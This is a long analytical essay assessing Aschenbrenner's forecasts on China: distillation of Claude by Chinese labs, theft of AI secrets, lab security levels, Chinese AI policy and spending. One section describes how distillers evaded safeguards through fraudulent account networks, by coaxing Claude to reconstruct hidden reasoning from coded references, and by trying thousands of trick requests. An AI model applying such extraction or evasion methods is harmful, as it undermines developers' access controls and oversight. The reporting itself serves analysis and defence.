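### Why a model's answers are worth copying

A language model learns to imitate the text it trains on. If that text includes thousands of good solutions to programming problems, with the steps written out, the model becomes more likely to take similar steps on problems it hasn't seen. The internet has few such solutions for long, complicated tasks, and experts charge a lot to write them, but a stronger model can produce them in minutes.

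In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner traced the technique to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Companies now routinely use it on their own models, and Google uses it to make its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

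A stronger model can also grade work that a program can't check, such as essays or open-ended research. If Claude grades each attempt against a list of criteria, its grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had used Claude this way.

Distillation transfers much less than a theft of the weights would. Toner stressed that it can only be one stage of training and can't reproduce a whole model. The distiller still needs a good model of its own to start from, and chips to train it on. The stronger model's answers reveal little about how its developer designed or trained it, and the distiller learns only about the tasks it asks about. Since the answers come from a model that is already in use, distillation by itself can help a company stay close behind the developer of that model but not overtake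 it.

### The accounts Anthropic traced

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Chinese companies get around this through resellers that open thousands of accounts under false identities and spread requests among them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. In February 2026 Anthropic said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

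Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. A company that can switch the model it learns from within a day will tend to stay a fairly constant distance behind, however fast those models improve.

The counts in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* are much larger:

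| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Anthropic gives no counts for two other companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax had set up its own reselling service behind a shell company. The counts cover such different periods that the table is a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over 14 days, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average.

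The companies also used exchanges for purposes other than generating training examples. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Anthropic, secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers for training. The forwarding also exposed Chinese secrets to Anthropic, an American company, which found surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, submitted by a user it believes had links to the Chinese military, and the full specifications of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme.

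The companies wanted Claude's reasoning above all, because a model learns more from the reasoning steps than from the final answer. Anthropic hides the raw reasoning and gives the customer's software a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

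Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, and it has not published the logs. But its attributions are specific. It matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff and traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. Just Security reports that OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that Google had documented similar attempts on Gemini. All three companies are unlikely to have invented the same thing.

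The claim that distillation produced Kimi K3 has less evidence behind it. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers saw no evidence of this and pointed to K3's technical innovations. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot partly supports them, because it describes requests that went mostly to Opus models and doesn't mention Fable 5. K3 came out in July, so exchanges from the end of Anthropic's counting period were too late to shape it.

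DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. When Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, the figure was 28 million responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Alibaba did not answer the state-owned *Global Times* before its deadline. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of kicking away the ladder. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic named three months later.

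China's commerce ministry replied in September that the accusations were groundless and that distillation was a normal practice that American companies also used on Chinese models. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry threatens countermeasures but does not discuss the fake accounts. It objects more to distillation being called an attack than to the claim that Chinese companies do it.

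### How much distillation explains

American officials and Toner disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was probably not the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind American ones. She thought several other causes, some legitimate and some not, mattered at least as much, and she warned against making policy as if all Chinese progress came from theft.

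The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show how much the companies want American outputs, but not how much the outputs improve their models. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain the discrepancy, but the advisory doesn't separate the versions, so it is weak evidence about the original R1.

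Toner testified before Anthropic published its largest figures. Even those figures represent little text compared with the amount used in the main stage of a model's training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. But text used late in training affects a model far more per token. A few thousand readable examples changed R1's general answers a great deal. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

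Distillation probably shortens the lag, especially in those skills, but it can't explain K3's new architecture or the trillions of tokens of ordinary text these models were trained on. The DeepSeek researchers who expected the lag to grow without American outputs thought it would reach nine months, which is still far short of years. This evidence fits Toner's judgement better than the agencies'.

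A better test began in the autumn, when American companies made distillation harder. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Customers who seem suspicious may have to prove their identity. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advised companies to alter their answers slightly when they suspect distillation, so that rivals learn less from them.

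The US government moved more slowly. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to named foreign companies. Distillation breaks the sellers' terms of service, but it isn't clear that it breaks American law.

By late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the Chinese industry as under pressure from both Washington and American labs, and The News International reported stalled flagship models at DeepSeek and Z.ai. The new restrictions on rented chips arrived in the same month, so nobody can tell whether they or the pressure from American labs delayed a given model. Moonshot has forecast the effect of losing chips alone. It usually leaves six months between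 major releases and expects 12 months or more if it loses all of its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Moonshot depends on foreign chips at least as much as on the outputs of foreign models.

### Linwei Ding and other thefts of secrets

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was public before Aschenbrenner wrote Situational Awareness. In early 2024 the US government announced the arrest of Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer who had worked at Google. Situational Awareness says he stole "key AI code" and suggests that there was much more such theft than was publicly known.

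In January 2026 Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Toner told the Senate that the verdict covered large volumes of confidential information that Ding had taken systematically in 2022 and 2023. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, said he took more than 500 documents. Much of the material concerned TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself. Ding therefore stole mostly chip and infrastructure secrets, not the training methods that worried Aschenbrenner most. Toner added that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, which are overwhelmingly TSMC's.

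A 2023 break-in at OpenAI is closer to what Aschenbrenner feared. An attacker got into the company's internal communication channels and took information about how it develops its technology. The *New York Times* revealed the break-in in July 2024, a month after his essays came out. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Toner cited both cases without attributing either to China.

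### Whether a recipe fits in an hour's call

Aschenbrenner's security chapter compares AI labs with quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street. He thought a lab's recipes could be explained in a one-hour call, and several people had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their trading firm's advantage. As he recognised, the comparison also suggests that labs could protect their secrets, because these trading firms do keep theirs.

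The most careful study of the question is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) from RAND, an American research organisation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI and security. Some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in a few words. An overheard phone call could have leaked the basic idea of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. But a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much to pass on in conversation. The experts worried more about people than about hacking, particularly employees who reveal information in casual conversation or at conferences.

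Aschenbrenner was right about some secrets but shouldn't have treated them all alike. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a stolen method is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, and only until others discover it independently. Chinese labs have the engineers, and they also seem to find many of the ideas themselves within months, which limits how much spying could help them.

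People can carry knowledge abroad without stealing a file. Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese lab offering an American company's researcher $100 million. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission, Andrew Lohn (2026) said that Beijing both tempts AI researchers to China, through schemes like the Thousand Talents Program, and coerces them. He thought American policies had helped Beijing by driving foreign talent away. A researcher who changes jobs legally leaves no record of what they explain to new colleagues, so this channel could be important without anyone being able to measure it.

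Lohn also expects tacit knowledge to become easier to steal, because companies are now writing down how their staff work so that AI agents can do the same jobs, and hackers can copy those records. This knowledge includes what engineers do when an EUV machine breaks down, without which the plans for the machine are of little use. Some know-how is also available through AI subscriptions. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude in research on model architectures and to build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and that SenseTime had Claude launch and monitor training runs. Aschenbrenner assumed that this kind of skill would spread through the people who have it.

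### How secure the labs are

In 2024 researchers at RAND defined five levels of security for model weights, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same categories of attacker to algorithmic secrets, which they call insights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, $1,000 |
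| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people for several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states, in a standard operation | 100 people for a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, $1 billion |

The security measures for model weights differ from those for insights. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, and a company can keep them on a small number of servers and limit how fast data can leave. Copying three terabytes would take about seven hours at one gigabit per second, but four weeks at ten megabits. Such a limit would not stop someone from leaking a secret that takes three sentences to explain. For insights, levels 1 and 2 are good ordinary practice, and level 3 adds programmes to catch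 disloyal employees. At levels 4 and 5, researchers would work in isolated, shielded rooms, under government-style vetting and with limits on whom they talk to and where they travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a company could do all of this without government help. A lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2.

The labs had not published self-ratings on this scale when Thiergart spoke in May 2025. She estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, that a few might have begun on level 4, and that some were much lower. This is an informed guess, since she co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry that is trying to make level 5 possible, but it is now a year and a half old. Her estimate for most labs is higher than the level 0 that Google DeepMind gave itself in 2024, although DeepMind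 used a different scale.

If Thiergart was right, a standard operation by a leading state would probably have succeeded against most American labs. RAND says such states can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year. Situational Awareness quotes a security expert who thought China could probably still steal an AGI's weights after a private company's crash security programme, if Beijing made the theft its top priority. How much China would spend on a theft therefore matters a great deal.

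Lohn argued that until recently China had limited reasons to steal American AI. In his view, American companies are trying to build the most capable models at any cost, while Chinese companies are trying to get cheap, adequate models to as many users as possible. The Chinese government blocks American AI services at home and worries that foreign models could contain hidden triggers. Building on a stolen American model would also fit poorly with its policy of self-reliance.

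He thought the balance was changing because the best models had become useful for hacking. Anthropic's Mythos was not on general sale, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Anthropic also held a backlog of thousands of unrepaired software flaws, which a spy agency would want even without the model. In September Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos. If labs keep their strongest models off the market and block distillation of the others, China will have a stronger reason to try to steal them.

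### What the lack of a public case proves

None of the thefts that Toner listed in April 2026 was of a frontier model's weights. The AI Prophecy Index likewise found no public evidence that China had obtained a complete set of such weights. This is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would have become public.

Suppose that before looking at the news you thought there was a 30% chance that a state had stolen a frontier model, and that 25% of such thefts become public. If no theft has occurred, you will certainly see no genuine case. If one has, you will still see none 75% of the time. The chance of a theft, given that there is no public case, is then:

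(0.30 × 0.75) ÷ (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70) = 24%

The silence lowers the estimate by only six points. Both inputs are illustrative, and the estimate depends heavily on the second. If 75% of thefts became public, the same silence would bring the estimate down to 10%. The share that becomes public seems more likely to be low, because a victim may not notice the theft, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Lohn describes the incident-reporting rules in California and New York as generic, and suggests that the federal government could require AI companies at least to report breaches.

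The account logs provide some better evidence. In the summer of 2026 Alibaba was using thousands of fake accounts to extract the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If it had the weights of either model, it could have generated this reasoning on its own chips, so it almost certainly didn't have them. The same argument applies to Moonshot and DeepSeek. This argument doesn't rule out a theft by an intelligence agency that kept the model for its own use.

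### Did the breakthroughs leak?

Aschenbrenner forecast that "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" between June 2025 and June 2026. No public evidence shows that this happened. Ding took his documents at least 18 months before the period began, and they were mostly about chips. The OpenAI break-in and DeepSeek's release of R1 also came before the period. The Mercor theft falls within the period but involved training data.

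Distillation comes closest to what Aschenbrenner forecast. In the months he predicted, Chinese companies obtained a huge amount of valuable material that American labs were trying to hide, and US agencies think Beijing probably knew. A generous reader could call the forecast half right. But the material consisted of transcripts of a model's reasoning, which are a product of the breakthrough and don't show how the lab achieved it. Aschenbrenner's remedies of vetting staff, separating teams and guarding offices would also have done little to stop a customer using a false name and a stolen credit card.

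The forecast hasn't failed either, because secrets are even easier to steal unnoticed than weights. If the prior is 70% and a leak has a 10% chance of becoming public, finding no public cases would lower the estimate only to 68%. The forecast is therefore unproven, and anyone who calls it right or wrong is relying mostly on what they already believed. His reason for making it has held up less well, since Chinese labs got past the data wall with methods they could largely work out for themselves.

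A court case could still settle the matter, but not soon. Ding was arrested one to two years after he took the documents and convicted about two years after that. On the same timetable, someone who stole a training method in early 2026 would face arrest in 2027 or 2028 and a verdict around 2030.

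## Policy documents, budgets and whether Beijing is racing

Aschenbrenner thought that once China's leaders understood AGI, they would go well beyond stealing the technology and mobilise the country to build it. Since his essays came out, the Chinese government has published two long documents on AI. They are mostly about spreading AI through the economy and replacing foreign technology, and neither reads like an order to mobilise. Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals.

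### The AI Plus programme

In August 2025 China's cabinet launched "AI Plus", a programme covering six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation (State Council, 2025). The examples include farm robots, virtual teachers, health assistants and AI that helps award public contracts. AGI doesn't appear in the programme's targets, the six fields or the passages on models and computing power.

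The programme's best-known target is 90% adoption of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents by 2030, with a goal of 70% by 2027. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes this as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which makes the target sound bigger than it is. The devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables, so sales of new phones alone could take China a long way towards the target.

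Science, the first of the six fields, is the closest to Aschenbrenner's idea of AGI, which he thinks matters above all because it can do research. But the State Council wanted AI to speed up work in areas such as biomanufacturing and 6G, and did not mention AI that improves AI. A later policy for factories, which CSET translated, aims to have three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing.

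The State Council promised more fiscal support for AI, but gave no sum.

### One clause on AGI

The five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026 is more ambitious. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. One clause, at the end of a sentence about agents, robots and swarms, concerns AGI. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* translates it as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A list of brain-research projects also includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

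Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The writer Johanna Costigan thinks the mention is deliberately modest. She notes in the forum that the Chinese phrase literally means "general-purpose AI", and that the government's 2026 work report left AGI out. The wording is weak evidence, because the same phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI. The omission from the work report is better evidence, because that report sets priorities for one year, and a government that expected AGI within a year or two would probably have included it.

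The rest of the plan supports her reading. It sets numerical targets for many things the government wants built, including 500,000 advanced 5G base stations and about 110 GW of nuclear power, but the chapters on science and AI contain no target for AI chips and no budget for AI. The government promises only "feasibility studies" for very large AI clusters.

The plan's most urgent language is about supply chains. It says the government will use "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and a few other technologies. Integrated circuits include AI chips, but AI itself appears in the next section, beside quantum technology and biotechnology. Chorzempa thinks the plan has a lot in common with America's AI Action Plan, and quotes the Chinese plan's reference to "fierce international competition". That phrase comes from an opening survey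 of China's whole situation. The nearest equivalent in the chapters on AI is a call to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, sees the plan as an attempt to get more out of scarce chips. A national network would send work to data centres with spare capacity, and Beijing would stop local officials from building data centres that nobody needs. Beijing could also use the network to see where the country's chips are, which would be useful in an emergency. But chips scattered across many provinces are much harder to use for a single training run than for serving users.

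### What the leadership worries about

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Ma, in the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (2026), interprets his attendance as a sign that AI had become a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. In *Full text* (2026), Xi asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. Another state outlet, CRI, reported in *시진핑 주석, 인공지능을 공동 번영과 공동 안전의 중요한 동력원으로 삼아야* (2026) that he called for AI to stay under human control.

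The speech suggests a leader who is paying attention to AI, but a diplomatic speech at a conference on global governance would be unlikely to announce a crash programme. Two months later China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that other countries could use AI for "cognitive warfare" and threaten China's political security. VandeHei concludes that the regime's greatest fear is AI turning against it. Aschenbrenner had allowed for this possibility, though he would not count on it. Beijing may now take AI seriously without having reached his conclusion about it.

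China's military is adopting AI too. Janes reports that the five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with more autonomous systems and networked information. A strategy of adopting AI can therefore still pose a military threat.

### Spending and revenue

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that the 13 Chinese companies it surveyed will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. It puts American data-centre investment at around $800 billion. The gap in venture capital is larger, according to figures from the state-backed Chinese firm CICC in The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026). The combined revenue of China's "six little AI dragons" is only 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, an article about an Epoch AI study from October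 2026.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 to 1 |
| Venture capital for AI, 2025 | $175 billion | $6 billion | 29 to 1 |
| Annualised AI revenue of leading developers, September 2026 | $105 billion | $11 billion | 10 to 1 |

The last row compares OpenAI and Anthropic with six Chinese companies. ByteDance earned about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ByteDance and Alibaba, because their figures mainly cover selling access to models and leave out most of what AI adds to their other businesses.

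Chinese AI is widely used despite its low revenue. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites an official figure of 140 trillion tokens a day for Chinese models in March 2026, against about 100 billion at the start of 2024. But subscriptions are cheap, few users pay, and anyone can sell access to an open model. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August, it had 88% of the model's traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter. Twenty days later, 26 competitors were offering the same model and Z.ai's share had fallen to 22%. Beijing's support for open models therefore helps adoption but makes it harder for developers to pay for the next training run.

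A government racing to AGI could make up the difference, and some of the official sums look large enough. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* finds that state venture funds invested $912 billion in strategic industries over a decade. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) was committed to government guidance funds over two decades. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* puts the 2025 science and technology budget at 1.24 trillion yuan.

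All three figures cover more than AI. The first two span many industries and probably count much of the same money, and the third covers all of science. The $912 billion comes to about $91 billion a year. Local governments, including those in poorer regions, often manage this money, whereas a crash programme would concentrate it in a few places. Rhodium Group expects that even more aggressive state investment would go mainly to chips, not to the companies developing frontier models.

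Spending is a better measure of means than of intent, though. Tencent's investment fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting chips. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in the second quarter of 2026 while its net profit fell 75%. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American companies covered a similar shortfall by selling bonds. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and share sales, so a fall in the stock market would make it harder for them to raise money. If the state then paid for the largest training runs itself, that would be much better evidence that Beijing is racing than anything in the five-year plan.

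### Companies that want AGI

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, and the company's use of its chips fits that aim. According to 张, DeepSeek devotes more than 70% of its computing power to training and less than 30% to serving users. Only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek, and the rest goes to other companies that host them. This suggests that revenue is not DeepSeek's main goal.

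Z.ai seems more commercial. In 2025 it made 73.7% of its revenue from custom installations for customers such as government agencies and banks, the kind of work that AI Plus encourages. The share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026 as Z.ai moved to selling access online. The company said custom installations were too expensive to deliver at scale; it did not make the change to pursue AGI.

Beijing largely leaves technical choices to the companies. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, points out in the DigiChina forum that the new plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes, even on state-funded projects. Charles Sun of Yale adds that the state uses subsidies and government contracts to make its preferred choices the cheapest, rather than telling firms which models to build.

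The American effort is also private, so China doesn't need a state AGI programme to be a serious rival. DeepSeek and Moonshot got within months of the frontier without one. But Aschenbrenner thought a mobilised state would give Chinese developers the resources to catch up, and so far they have had to compete without that support. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

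### Turning down Nvidia's chips

The strongest evidence against a sprint is that Beijing discouraged and delayed purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington began to allow sales in January 2026. Rhodium Group says shipments began in August. Seven months of sales at the pace of Nvidia's October quarter would have brought China about 190,000 to 220,000 H100-equivalents, or up to a quarter of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. That is an upper limit on what Beijing gave up, because American licensing probably caused some of the delay. A government that shared Aschenbrenner's view that AGI is plausible by 2027 would probably not have turned those chips down.

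Limiting purchases of Nvidia chips makes sense as industrial policy. Every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company buys is a lost sale for Huawei and gives engineers one less reason to fix the faults in Huawei's software. Sun describes the other half of the policy, which is support for domestic products. The Ministry of Finance has proposed treating them as 20% cheaper when officials compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved the power costs of some data centres that use Chinese chips.

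The policy shows signs of working. Fortune (2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese processors. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told the magazine that this would have been inconceivable when the export controls began in October 2022. The model matched American releases from about five months earlier. The claim about the chips comes from Meituan, and a Chinese company would have reasons not to disclose any foreign ones. If the claim is true, training on Chinese chips is further along than DeepSeek's failed attempt with R2 suggested.

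Beijing has not been consistent about American chips. It accepted H200s in the end, and dealers can still legally sell smuggled chips inside China. It seems to want its companies to have American chips when they badly need them, but not to depend on them. Nvidia's sudden halt to shipments in November showed the risk of dependence. Beijing may also have held back from accepting the chips to gain leverage in trade talks or because it distrusted American hardware, and it could have had either motive without holding any view about AGI.

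### A race for AGI or for adoption

Analysts disagree about what the same Chinese policies mean. Costigan thinks officials want companies to get value out of current AI and treat AGI as a research topic for later. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the Berlin think tank MERICS, describes the strategy as self-reliance, diffusion and a lot of hype. She expected the planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer interfaces, which an American lab would not choose as its shortest route to AGI.

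Others see more ambition at the frontier. A RAND study finds that under Xi, China's technology policy has moved from catching up to national security, self-reliance and "frontier leadership". Triolo, in the forum, calls AI the plan's organising logic for transforming industry, and notes that banks are increasing their lending to technology firms, some by around 30%. Beijing could have these ambitions without believing that superintelligence is close, since a government can want the world's best AI industry for the same reasons it wants the best car industry.

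The two sides disagree partly about what it would take to win. Recorded Future, a security firm, judged in 2025 that the spread of AI would very likely matter more than innovation in deciding which country benefits most. If so, China is competing hard where it matters most. Aschenbrenner argued nearly the opposite, that factories full of ordinary AI will not help the loser much if an intelligence explosion decides the outcome. Chinese policy is therefore a sensible strategy only if AI progress stays gradual, which suggests that Beijing expects it to.

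### Preparing for a longer race

Aschenbrenner's best defense is that self-reliance may be how a patient government prepares for AGI. If Xi expects AGI around 2035, it makes sense to give up some Nvidia chips in 2026 to build an industry that Washington can't cut off. The evidence on Nvidia is consistent with both a government that doubts AGI and one that expects it later. But this defense keeps the claim that Beijing is racing only by abandoning Aschenbrenner's timetable, under which a country that is ready in 2035 has already lost.

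Public documents are also unlikely to reveal a secret project. Roosevelt did not mention the Manhattan Project in his speeches. A secret training cluster would still need several hundred thousand scarce chips, and their usual buyers would notice if that many went missing. A research group of a few hundred people, or a contingency plan to take over companies' data centres, would leave much less evidence.

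Such a takeover is also the fastest way that policy could change. By ChinaTalk's count, the chips inside China at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s, around 1.5 times that of Colossus 2. Beijing could in principle give all of it to one developer within months. But the developer would get a mixture of incompatible chips spread over many sites, and adding to them would take years because of the memory shortage.

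It is also too early to fully judge Aschenbrenner's prediction about Beijing. He expected companies worth $10 trillion to be one of the signs that would change minds there. Global Neighbours, republishing an article from the Chinese magazine Caixin, gives valuations from the first half of 2026 of $852 billion for OpenAI and $900 billion for Anthropic. If Beijing reacts to AI's economic importance, as he thought it would, the strongest pressure may still be to come.

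### Whether American talk changed Chinese policy

*Against Aschenbrenner* objected that talk of a race could start one. American actions have clearly changed Chinese policy. Triolo notes that Beijing wrote its previous five-year plan before the main export controls and treated chips and AI in it as ordinary parts of modernisation. The new plan focuses much more on bottlenecks and control of critical technologies.

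An effect of American talk about AGI is harder to find. If it had alarmed Beijing, the plan should contain more about AGI and giant clusters. The largest changes are in self-reliance, which the export controls would produce even without any American talk of superintelligence. The rise from six mentions of AI to 52 doesn't help to separate the causes, since ChatGPT also appeared between the two plans. China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 dates from 2017, seven years before Aschenbrenner's essays.

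Talk could have affected Beijing indirectly, because fear of Chinese AI helped justify the controls in Washington, and the controls then changed Chinese policy. Direct evidence would have to come from inside the Party, such as internal papers or officials' memoirs that cite American AGI plans as the reason for a decision. Until such evidence appears, the most useful sign is when Beijing funds the giant clusters in the five-year plan. It is probably reacting to Washington if it funds them soon after an American announcement, before Chinese factories can make the chips to fill them, and probably following its own industrial schedule if it waits for the chips.

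## Why other countries and companies were left out

Aschenbrenner's China chapter depends on the Chinese government deciding to race, and there is little sign so far that it has. He could also have overlooked another rival. Situational Awareness does not argue that a third country could not build AGI, or that governments matter more in the race than companies do.

### Allies, hosts and thieves

Britain has the largest part in Aschenbrenner's account of any country outside the two-way race. When he warns that American labs are handing their secrets to Beijing, he says the leading Chinese labs will be in "San Francisco and London". London is the home of Google DeepMind, and he counts Britain in an "American-led coalition of democracies" that he says must stay ahead of the authoritarian powers. The other members have little to do. In his plan, the United States leads, and once it has clearly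 won, it offers China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accept limits on it. He models the plan on nuclear policy, where American military power backed the rules against proliferation.

Aschenbrenner wants American companies to build their clusters at home rather than in "dictatorships that offer easy money", mainly those in the Gulf. Situational Awareness describes Russia, Iran and North Korea as skilled hackers. North Korea worries him most because it has a biological weapons programme. He thinks its small circle of scientists may limit that programme, and that a stolen superintelligence would remove the limit.

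The possibility of other countries stealing AI models doesn't fit well with the idea of a two-country race. Aschenbrenner himself says that if the labs stay insecure, several rogue states might also be close to superintelligence. His worst case, the theft of an automated AI researcher, doesn't depend on the thief being China, since Russia could also use the stolen model if it had enough chips to run copies of it.

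### A reason to single out China

*America's Superintelligence Project* explains in a footnote why it leaves out other countries. It says that other powers have probably penetrated the American labs too, but that China is an aggressive adversary with the technical talent, energy production and, "for now", access to chips that a genuine competitor needs.

Aschenbrenner could have used the same argument. To build AGI, a country needs people who can train frontier models, electricity for very large clusters, and chips to put in them. China is the only country hostile to the United States that has all three. Failing any one of these conditions rules a country out, so the argument still holds if Britain has the talent and Saudi Arabia has the energy.

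The footnote's hostility criterion removes every friendly country, however capable, so its list covers threats to the United States rather than everyone who could build AGI. The footnote also omits money, which the Gulf states could use to buy some of the other things it lists. Electricity excludes hardly anyone at the present scale, since Colossus 2 needs less than one gigawatt for its computers and many countries generate far more than that. The claim that there is no third contender therefore depends mostly on chips and talent.

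### Where the chips have gone

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 and China about 10%, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. As 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI can use customs records to see where they go next. It then adds the chips that China makes for itself, which never cross a border.

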